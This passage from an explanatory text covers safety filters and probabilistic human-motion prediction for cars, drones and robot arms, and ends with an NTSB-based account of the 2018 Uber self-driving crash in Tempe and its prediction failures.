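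Most barrier filters need equations for how the machine moves. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) uses such equations for a test car, including its tyre forces, to stop a human driver from spinning out while drifting. In one simulation, the driver requested 856 newton metres of torque at the rear axle and the filter removed up to 678 of them. The filter prevented only slides from which the car could not recover, so the car could keep sliding. The team then tested the filter on a real car on a closed course.

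Oh and colleagues had no equations for their car. They used Assetto Corsa, a commercial simulator with realistic physics, and treated it as a black box. A neural network learned Q by trial and error. After each step in the simulator, training moved the network's estimate of Q(s, a) towards

min(g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′))

(This update is simplified.) The states just before a crash get negative values first. Repeated updates then pass this information back to the earlier states and commands that led there. Once trained, the network can score any command directly, so the filter does not need a model of the car at runtime either.

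### What 83 drivers experienced

Oh and colleagues tested the filter with 83 people of varied skill, who drove the simulator in person. Each person was in one of three groups: no assistance, the last-resort filter or the barrier filter. Everyone drove three sessions, with the filters active only in the second. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas describes the no-assistance condition as a control or placebo.

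Drivers with the barrier filter had close to zero failures per minute, counting both collisions and departures from the track. The table compares the second sessions of all three groups.

| Measure | Barrier filter compared with no assistance | Barrier filter compared with last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Significantly fewer | Fewer, not significant |
| Confidence in the system's safety | Significantly higher | Higher, not significant |
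| Sense of control | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) | No significant difference | Significantly less |
| Rated smoothness | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The barrier filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, 30.3% of the time compared with 19.7%, but its corrections were smaller, averaging 0.184 on the study's scale compared with 0.305. Multiplying frequency by average size gives roughly the same total correction for both filters, so the barrier filter mainly spread it over more of the drive. People still felt more in control with the barrier filter, which suggests that they object to large, sudden corrections more than to frequent ones. The feeding arm also helped early, but its users felt less in control than with blending, perhaps because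 it pursued goals it had chosen itself.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter improves safety without reducing the driver's sense of control or comfort. The comparison with the last-resort filter supports this better than the comparison with no assistance. The unassisted group gave the highest ratings for control and smoothness, and the groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate loss of either.

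A filter could also encourage drivers to take more risks. In the earlier driving study, people deliberately drove at the edge of safety when they had assistance. A filter can protect such a driver while it is active and correct, but a driver who depends on it may drive worse in a car without one.

### Making no assumptions about the driver

The main argument for this approach is that it should work for any driver. V depends on what the car can do from its current state under the fallback policy, so the filter doesn't rely on the driver's cooperation. It has no list of goals that could omit the right one, and no β to tune. A novice, an expert and someone with a tremor who give the same command in the same state get the same correction. By contrast, the arm that checked for unknown tasks could misclassify a tremor as a new goal and stop helping.

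In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) describe a racing assistant that does infer intent. It estimates whether a driver wants to pass the car ahead or stay behind it, or to keep to that car's left or right, and then adds its own steering and acceleration to the driver's. Four members of that team later worked on the safety filter.

On a 960-metre section with several sharp turns, the assistant increased average progress along the track for all four kinds of driver. A similar assistant that did not infer intent reduced progress for drivers who wanted to pass and for those who wanted to stay behind. In the left-or-right test, this second assistant tended to hold the car behind its opponent to avoid a collision. An assistant that tries to speed the driver up without knowing what the driver wants may therefore impose its own plan.

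These results come from simulated drivers, with only five in each condition and large differences between them. DeCastro and colleagues also warn that wrong guesses are dangerous. If the assistant steers right when the driver wants to go left, they will work against each other and the car will probably crash or spin.

The safety filter does not guess the driver's intent, so it cannot guess wrong, but it also cannot help the driver overtake. On a feeding arm, a filter could stop the fork from hitting the user's face, but a person with a sip-and-puff device would still have to steer the arm all the way to the food. For people who need help to reach a goal, a filter can therefore supplement intent inference but not replace it. It can check the person and robot's combined command, so that a wrong guess about the goal wastes time but does not cause a collision.

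### Deciding what counts as a failure

The filter needs a definition of failure, which on ordinary roads can depend on what the driver is trying to do. Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, put a barrier filter on a real car and asked the driver to try to steer out of a virtual lane at 6, 8 and 10 metres a second. The driver could not see the lane's edges. The filter kept the car in the lane every time, with sideways acceleration below 2 metres per second squared, and changed the steering only near the edge.

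The same filter would hold back a driver who wanted to change lanes, turn off the road or swerve around a cyclist. Vörös and colleagues assume that a separate, higher-level system, which they do not study, will judge what the driver intends. The car would therefore still have to infer intent to decide when the filter should be active. A racetrack avoids most of this problem because drivers rarely have a good reason to leave it.

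Even on a track, the designer has to compare different kinds of failure. If a driver can avoid a stopped car only by crossing the grass, the choice is between leaving the track and hitting the car. A filter that measures both failures with a single margin would treat a metre off the track as equal to a metre of overlap with the other car, unless the designer had given collisions more weight.

People also differ in how much intervention they want. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a filter that communicates by applying forces to the user's hand and learns its barrier settings from a few demonstrations by each user. In simulation and on hardware, this brought the forces closer to those users had demonstrated. In the racing filter, φ would be the natural setting to personalise, because an expert might prefer later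 corrections than a beginner. The filter would then depend on some information about the driver, but a poor choice of φ would annoy the driver before it made the filter unsafe.

### Errors in the learned value function

The barrier condition keeps the car safe only if V and Q are correct. In the test by Vörös and colleagues, the car briefly left the set of states the filter was supposed to keep it in, because their model ignored the tyres' sideways slip and some flexibility in the steering. The car still stayed in the lane because they had made that set smaller than necessary. A neural network's errors are harder to allow for. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) note in their review of the field, *The Safety Filter*, that data-driven methods lack well-understood guarantees. Tabbara (2025) points out in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* that a learned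 value can differ from the margin the learned fallback policy achieves.

One remedy is to treat a state as safe only if its learned value exceeds a threshold δ, instead of zero. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses conformal prediction to choose δ so that, with a stated confidence, fewer than a chosen proportion of the states with values above it are unsafe. In the simplest case, engineers fix δ in advance, pick 459 random states with values above it and run the fallback policy from each. If the policy never fails, they can be 99% confident that it fails from fewer than 1% of such states, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is about 0.01.

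This guarantee concerns randomly chosen states, but a racing driver spends much of each lap near the limit of the tyres' grip, where a small error in V matters most. If the unsafe 1% lies there, the filter could fail far more often than 1% of the time. The joystick mapping had the same weakness, since it could achieve 90% coverage overall and still miss at the moment of the grasp.

Variation between drivers still matters to a learned filter. The theory covers every driver, but the network learned from a limited set of states, and an unusual driving style can take the car into states unlike those in the training data. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) addresses part of this problem by concentrating the training data on states at the boundary between safe and unsafe, for use in human-driven cars at the limits of handling. Oh and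 colleagues also trained and tested the racing filter in the same simulator, whereas real driving involves worn tyres, wet patches and sensor errors that may be missing from the training data.

### Other drivers still need a prediction

A filter can ignore its own driver's intentions because it can override that driver's commands, but it cannot override other drivers. To calculate V near another car, the designer must therefore either predict what that car will do or assume it will make the most harmful moves it could. Under the worst-case assumption, V is the best margin the filter can secure against those moves.

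Suppose two cars are side by side on a straight, a metre apart. If the filter assumes that the rival may swerve at any moment, V may already be negative, and the filter would never have let the driver pull alongside. If it assumes that the rival will hold its line, the driver can overtake, but the filter has no protection against a swerve. Tian and colleagues faced the same choice when designing the roundabout monitor described earlier. Auto GCAS avoids this choice because the ground does not move. For a machine near moving people, a designer can look for a compromise by adjusting the safety margin to the errors in recent forecasts, as with the drone near a walking person.

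## A drone that keeps clear of a walking person

A small drone flies across a room while a person walks through the same room. The person does not steer the drone, so it can't respond to a poor forecast by handing back control, as the robot arm with an unknown task did. The drone has to choose its own motion even when its model of the person is wrong.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, using a drone that flew at up to 0.25 metres a second in each direction and a person who walked at about 1 metre a second. They counted it as a collision if the drone was inside a 30-centimetre square centred on the person, at any height. A drone in the middle of that square would need 0.6 seconds to get out, and the person would walk about 60 centimetres in that time. The drone is too slow to dodge at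 the last moment, so it has to forecast where the person will go.

The drone forecasts the person's path with the Boltzmann model. The cost of a step is its length plus the distance left to the goal afterwards, so the most likely behaviour under the model is to walk straight to a known goal. The researchers put a coffee spill in the person's way and left it off the drone's map, so the model assigns a higher cost to walking around the spill than to walking straight through it. A drone that relies completely on this model keeps forecasting a straight walk and may fly into the person's actual path.

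### Updating β at every step

The robot arm calculated one value of β for each goal from the whole motion so far. The drone instead keeps a belief over about ten values of β, spaced on a logarithmic scale, and updates it after each observed movement:

new belief in β ∝ P(a | s, g, β) × old belief in β

Suppose β can take only two values, 0.05 and 10. The person takes half-metre steps in one of eight directions, and the goal is far ahead. A step straight ahead adds nothing to the total distance, a diagonal step forward adds about 0.15 metres and a step directly to the left or right adds 0.5 metres. With β = 10, a straight step has a probability of 0.68 and a step to the left has a probability of 0.005. With β = 0.05, every direction has a probability of 0.12 or 0.13. A straight step is therefore about five times as likely with β = 10, and a step to the left is about 27 times as likely with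 β = 0.05.

The drone also gives older evidence less weight, because a model that has worked well for a minute can stop working when the person reaches an obstacle. Before each update, the drone moves the belief slightly towards equal probabilities. In the last column of the table, it moves the belief a tenth of the way.

| What the person has done | Belief in β = 10, all evidence kept | Belief in β = 10, old evidence fading |
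|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three steps straight ahead | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Then one step to the left | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Then another step to the left | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Fading has little downside while the person walks straight, and it makes the drone react to the first sidestep instead of the second. If the goal is also unknown, the drone can keep a probability for each combination of goal and β.

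### From a forecast to a flight path

To predict where the person will walk, the drone calculates the probability of each possible next step from their current position, averaged over its belief about β. It then repeats this from every position the person might have reached, producing a map of probabilities for each future moment. The probability is concentrated in a narrow strip towards the goal when β is high and spreads in all directions when β is low.

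The drone rejects any point on a planned path where the estimated probability of a collision is above 1%. In the example with fading evidence, the probability that the person's next step goes left is 0.7% after three straight steps, so the drone could fly close to them on that side. After one step to the left, the probability is 8%, and the drone rejects the same path. The collision estimate also allows for the drone's errors in following a path, using a worst-case limit that the researchers calculated in advance.

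The 1% limit applies to each moment separately, so the estimate can understate a path's total risk. A path with four risky moments of 0.8% each would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 3.2%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that constant replanning reduces the danger, because the drone can abandon a path as soon as the estimated risk rises. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same method, describes the paths as meeting the chosen collision probability only "to a good approximation".

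### What the recorded walks showed

Sixteen people each walked three routes, giving 48 recordings. The researchers replayed the recordings while a simulated drone flew through the same space, and compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. On the third route, people walked to two goals that were in the drone's model and then back to the start, which the model did not include as a goal.

| Route | Distance from the person with inferred β | Flight time with inferred β |
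|---|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | Similar to both fixed values | Similar to both |
| Known goal, unseen coffee spill | Greater than with either fixed value | Shorter than with either |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar to both | Several seconds shorter than with either |

Inferring β therefore improved safety on only one of the three routes. With the unknown goal, it saved time but did not keep the drone farther from the person.

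More surprisingly, with the coffee spill, the drone with a low fixed β came closer to people than the drone that inferred β, and it also took longer. A drone that always treats its model as unreliable might be expected to be slow but safe, so this result counts against the idea that more caution always helps.

Fisac and colleagues do not explain the result, but the 1% rule may be responsible. A very low β spreads the forecast so thinly that no single place looks dangerous. If the forecast covered the 3.66-metre-square room evenly, the probability of the person being in any given 30-centimetre square would be only 0.67%. That is below the limit, so the drone could plan to fly directly in front of someone. The allowance for tracking errors would raise this probability somewhat.

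A recorded walker also can't react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person ignores it, and reason that any attempt to avoid a collision can only help. It usually does, but two people who meet in a corridor sometimes step the same way, and someone startled by a drone might move the same way it does. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration, without measured results.

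### Avoiding every likely step

A robot can instead guard against a set of possible movements without weighting them by probability. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues tested this in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019), using a wheeled robot whose model of the person contained two goals. The person walked straight between them. A Bayesian predictor gave too little probability to the space straight ahead of the person, and in simulation the robot hit them.

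The alternative method counts a person's action as likely if its probability (strictly, its probability density) is at least δ, and ignores all other actions. It then finds every position the person could reach through likely actions alone, and the robot avoids all of those positions.

Suppose each step straight ahead has a probability of 0.3. Ten such steps have a combined probability of about six in a million, so a predictor that multiplies probabilities nearly rules them out. With δ = 0.2, each step is likely enough to include in the set, so the robot stays clear of the whole route. The set is still smaller than the set of all places the person could physically reach, and avoiding all of those would leave the robot little room. If δ is too high, though, the set leaves out movements that people do make.

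In this test the robot passed the person safely in simulation and in a demonstration with a real robot. The predictor used for comparison updated its belief about the goal but not about β, so the test doesn't show that avoiding a set works better than inferring β.

Bansal and colleagues also used their method to calculate how long a robot needs to become confident in a model. In one example, the person either walks nearly straight or moves at random, and the robot initially gives straight walking a probability of 0.1. If the person does walk straight, that probability takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach 0.9, depending on how much the person wavers. A designer could have the robot guard against both kinds of behaviour for the first 11.2 seconds, though in a small room the person might have left by then.

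### Forecasting for several people

The 2018 drone had to avoid one person. A robot needs a separate forecast for each additional person, and slow forecasts are dangerous when the robot moves faster. If a person walking at 1.42 metres a second and a robot moving at 1 metre a second head straight towards each other, they get 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, sped up the calculation with random samples. Their system creates 8,192 simulated copies of the person. For each copy it draws a goal and a value of β from the current belief, then draws one step after another from the Boltzmann model. The share of copies that end up in a place estimates the probability that the person will be there. A graphics processor moves all the copies at once,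 so a forecast for one person takes 8 milliseconds, about 300 times faster than a plain version on an ordinary processor. That allows 125 forecasts a second for one person, but the rate was 11 a second in a test with five people and more possible goals.

The researchers tested the system on a real wheeled robot moving at up to 1.1 metres a second in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. The planner added a large penalty to any path point with an estimated collision probability of at least 10%. This rule is looser than the drone's because the limit is ten times as high and the planner can still choose a penalised path if it finds no better one.

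At first the robot was too cautious around several people, because the forecasts of their movements filled most of the free space. The researchers changed the model to rule out fast walking as the next action when the camera showed someone standing still. This shrinks the forecast but makes the robot less prepared for a person who suddenly sets off.

Lu and colleagues report near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They give no collision rate and do not compare their method with another, so the study shows that the forecasts are fast enough for a moving robot but not how safe the robot is. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, a reaction that neither their model nor the 2018 model includes.

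Model confidence can also correct forecasts that do not come from a Boltzmann model. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to a neural network that forecasts how cars will move. When confidence is low, the method widens the range of actions the network predicts.

### A margin that grows near a worker's hand

The methods so far change the forecast. A designer can instead keep the forecast and change how much distance the robot leaves around it. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, did this for a factory robot arm working close to a person's hand. A neural network forecasts the hand's position over the next second, along with the likely error. A barrier function, like the one in the racing car, then keeps the arm at least this far from the forecast position:

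required distance = d_min + min(k · s, d_min)

Here d_min is the normal minimum distance, s is the spread of the forecast along the line between arm and hand, and k is the weight given to the spread. If d_min is 10 centimetres and k is 5, a spread of 1 centimetre raises the required distance to 15 centimetres. A spread of 2 centimetres or more raises it to the maximum of 20, which is capped so that one very uncertain forecast can't drive the arm out of the workspace. When no motion keeps the required distance, the controller can violate it at a high penalty, so the distance is not strictly guaranteed.

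In the first test, another robot raised a wooden hand at up to 1 metre a second beneath the moving arm. In the second, one person copied this movement during a handover task. The table compares the method with a standard barrier, which uses only the hand's current position, and with a predictive barrier that ignores uncertainty. A breach means the arm crossed the safety limit by more than a centimetre.

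| Controller | Breaches per run, wooden hand | Time (s) | Breaches per run, person | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier | 43.0 | 5.9 | 94.3 | 5.8 |
| Predictive barrier | 13.3 | 6.7 | 34.3 | 5.7 |
| Barrier with uncertainty | 0.2 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

The arm breached the limit far less often without taking longer. Other changes to the controller produced some of the gain, since a version with k = 0 had 7 breaches per run with the wooden hand. Using the uncertainty cut this to 0.2.

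It is less clear that the margin had to vary. With k = 5, the cap applies whenever the spread exceeds a fifth of d_min, so the arm may have kept the doubled distance much of the time. Busellato and colleagues did not test a fixed margin of twice d_min, which would have separated the effect of varying the margin from that of enlarging it. The evidence on human variability is also limited, because the second test had one operator, a prescribed movement and three runs.

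### Setting the margin with conformal risk control

The factory arm's designers chose k by trying several values. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, instead calculate the margin from past forecasting errors. Conformal prediction, which was used for the joystick mapping, limits how often errors exceed a margin. They use a related method, conformal risk control, which can also limit how far errors exceed the margin on average.

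Let B be the amount by which a robot's command satisfies the barrier condition, given what the person really does. B̂ is the same quantity calculated from the forecast. For a margin λ, the loss is the part of the error that the margin fails to cover:

L(λ) = max(0, |B − B̂| − λ)

With n past cases, the method chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + L_max) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding L_max, the largest possible loss, allows for a bad result in the next case. Gonzales and colleagues also give recent errors more weight, because successive moments in an encounter are not independent. The robot may then use only commands for which B̂ is at least λ.

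Suppose there are 999 past errors, α is 0.01 and L_max is 4, so the losses may add up to at most 6. If 990 errors are 0.5 and nine are 1.5, λ has to be 0.83. If the nine large errors are 3 instead, λ rises to 2.33. Ordinary conformal prediction with 99% coverage would give a margin of 0.5 in both cases, because the margin depends on the number of misses and not their size. Size matters for a robot near people, since a small error may only bring the robot a little too close while a large one may cause a collision.

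The researchers turn the limit on the average loss into a probability of staying safe by using the fact that a non-negative quantity with a small average can rarely be large. The chance that an error exceeds λ by more than ε is at most α/ε. With α = 0.01, a 99% guarantee needs an extra margin of ε = 1. This margin is large because the barrier measures squared distance and the safety radius is 1 metre.

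One version of the robot uses a fixed λ, and another uses a small neural network to estimate a suitable λ from features of the current situation, such as the distance to the person. The researchers tested both in simulation, in 100 head-on meetings where the person randomly passed on the left or right and in 500 runs through crowds. The crowds came from a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians.

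| Test and controller | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no margin | 16.0% | 57.0% | 100.0% |
| One person, fixed margin | 0.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% |
| One person, adaptive margin | 2.0% | 15.0% | 78.0% |
| Crowd, no margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Crowd, fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Crowd, adaptive margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin gave the best compromise but fell short of the researchers' 99% safety target. They attribute this to errors in the network that estimates λ. The calculation's guarantee applies to the calibrated margins and does not extend to a network that imitates them. Both versions could also fail if people behaved differently from those in the calibration data. The recorded pedestrians had never encountered a robot, so even an accurate model of them might not describe how people walk near one.

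### When every path looks risky

With the fixed margin, the robot reached its goal in only 14% of head-on meetings and 31.6% of crowd runs. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* describes a severe form of this failure, the ["freezing robot problem"], in which the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

A robot can freeze even when each of its forecasts is reasonable. Suppose three people, each 60 centimetres wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 4 metres wide, leaving 2.2 metres free. If the robot widens its forecast for each person by 20 centimetres on each side for every second it looks ahead, the three forecasts total 4.2 metres at two seconds and block the corridor. Better calibration may not help, because people's positions really are uncertain two seconds ahead. The forecasts leave out that people will move aside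 for the robot, as they do for each other.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) proposes adding this cooperation to the forecast. In 488 runs among real crowds, a planner that included it performed about as well as a person steering the robot remotely, at densities of nearly 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. But some people don't cooperate, because they are distracted or can't see the robot. A robot that relies on people to make room needs a way to detect this, such as the estimate of β in the roundabout monitor.

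Stopping is not always safe either. In the crowd simulations by Gonzales and colleagues, the more cautious robot, which kept a fixed margin, collided more than three times as often as the one with an adaptive margin. They do not explain why, but it may be because a robot that fails to get through a crowd stays in people's way for longer.

For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. They discuss a "halting problem" that earlier research found with self-driving cars. When a robot stops suddenly, people nearby can't tell whether it is letting them pass, so they may stop as well. If the robot and a person then start moving at the same moment, they can block each other again. A stop that is safe by the planner's calculations can therefore make people's next movements harder to predict.

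In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) designed a controller for a four-legged robot without assuming that braking is safe. The controller adjusts its safety margins with a form of conformal prediction. Its planner penalizes paths that violate these margins instead of ruling them out, so it can always produce a path. A separate check then tests whether the path respects the full margins. If it doesn't, the robot tests alternatives, such as slowing down or turning while braking. If none passes, the robot brakes and records that it could not certify any action as safe.

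These records enter the safety guarantee directly:

share of steps too close to someone ≤ δ + r + share of steps with an undetected person or no certified action

Here δ is the target miss rate and r is an allowance that shrinks very slowly as the robot runs, roughly in proportion to 1/ln T after T steps. With the method's scaling constant set to 1, r is still 17 percentage points after 10,000 steps. If δ is 5% and the robot has no certified action in one step out of ten, the limit is at least 15%. Guo and colleagues report a good balance between avoiding collisions and reaching the goal in simulations and on the real robot, but the formula guarantees very little for a short walk through a crowd.

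## The 2018 Tempe crash and a predictor that did not expect jaywalking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own automated driving system. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes, with a human operator in the driver's seat.

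The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a design that relied on the assumptions that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and that the operator would watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### How the class determined the path

The car detected objects with a laser scanner (lidar), radars and cameras. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and generated several possible paths for it. It based these paths on the typical goal of that class and on the object's tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it).

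The software usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, which it treated as static and ignored unless the object was directly in the car's way. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from their speed and direction if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

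The car's software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
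| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The much simpler constant-velocity model, which gave the most false alarms in the wheelchair study, would have done better. The radar first detected Herzberg about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. By 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the left lane, about 6 metres from the kerb, so she was walking at nearly 1.8 metres a second. At that speed she would be almost 13 metres from the kerb 3.9 seconds later, in the car's lane, which ran from about 10 to 14 metres. The model would have predicted the collision while the car was still 74 metres away, and the car needed only about 42 metres to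 stop, even with the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

The software also predicted Herzberg's path wrongly when it had some history to work with. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, her classification stayed the same and she moved well over a metre sideways, but the predicted path still ran along the left lane. The software apparently gave more weight to the goal it associated with that class than to her movement.

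Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company also used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers. The central reservation had brick paving that looked like a path, although four signs told pedestrians not to cross.

The NTSB also found that the methamphetamine level in Herzberg's blood strongly indicated impairment, and concluded that impairment may have affected her decision to cross in front of the car. A predictor for public roads has to account for people who misjudge traffic as well as people who break traffic laws.

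### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as static. By 1.2 seconds, Herzberg was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. The software now classified the situation as an emergency, meaning that avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

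In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the car gave no warning that the delay had begun.

After that second, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent a collision. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

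Removing the delay alone would probably have helped only a little. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within the same limits, would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later raised the limit on how quickly braking could change from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been just over 20 mph.

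The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. The Volvo system was a last-resort filter like the kind that protects fighter pilots, and Uber did not fully replace it. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results may overstate how well the system would have worked.

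### The operator who was supposed to be watching

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and banned them from using phones.

The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. A camera inside the car showed that she looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes when the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds, and she started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

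Street lights lit the crossing, and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her note unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no such activity.

The operator's inattention was also predictable. People monitor automation poorly and get worse at spotting failures when failures are rare, and she had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. The design in effect used a deterministic predictor of the operator that always predicted she would be watching the road. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving that night.

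Uber could have measured this, because every test car had a camera facing the operator. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. The company knew about the problem, because it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried a second person, who noted unusual events on a laptop. After the tablet made note-taking easier, Uber removed this person, which also let it run more cars. The remaining operator now had an extra task, and nobody else was in the car who might have noticed the pedestrian or the phone.

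The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB did not list the faulty prediction as a cause in its own right, but covered it in a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of its software's known limits.

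Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the investigators named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor, even though they recognised that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips. This is a fair criticism of the design, because replacing the operator would have left the same weakness in place. But the operator was also breaking a rule she knew, and someone who was only bored might have looked up in time.

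Even an attentive operator may have too little time to prevent a collision. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes self-driving software that could move the car sideways with little warning, leaving the operator on board much less time to intervene.

### What an estimate of uncertainty would have changed

Uber's software generated several possible paths for each object, but none of the paths it generated for Herzberg led across the road. Assigning probabilities to those paths would not have helped, just as a robot arm cannot infer a goal that is missing from its list.

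It would have been more useful for the software to keep a probability for each class and a single history for the object, instead of switching from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle". The drone described earlier rejects any path with a collision risk above 1% at any moment. A car with a similar rule would have changed its plan if the software had given a 10% probability to the object being a pedestrian who would keep walking at the same speed.

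An estimate of model confidence might also have worked, since a vehicle or bicycle travelling along a lane does not steadily move sideways across it. But the estimate needs several observations in a row. If the software had discarded these with the rest of the history each time it reclassified the object, confidence would have returned to its starting value several times in the last four seconds.

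The car could have slowed down without being certain. If it had begun braking at a gentle 2 metres per second squared when Herzberg entered the left lane, it would have reached the point of impact a second later than it did, at about 23 mph. She might have been out of the way by then, and an impact would have been less severe. But the car would also have slowed down for many harmless objects that it could not classify. Uber was already worried about false alarms, and if the predictor had been uncertain too often, its engineers might have suppressed the response again.

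Even with a better forecast, the operator would still have been watching her phone, and the car would still have responded badly to any hazard it recognised late.

Uber changed several of these things before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object. The company also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

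In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. The simulation tested the changes together, so it does not show how much the new goal contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at 25 mph or less, where hard braking is needed less often.

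### Later recalls that name prediction

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States file recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even when the remedy is a software update. In at least five reports from 2022 to 2025, companies listed a wrong prediction of another road user's movement as all or part of the defect. In all five, those road users were vehicles or cyclists, not pedestrians. The reports can't show how common such errors are, since a company may correct many of them without a recall.

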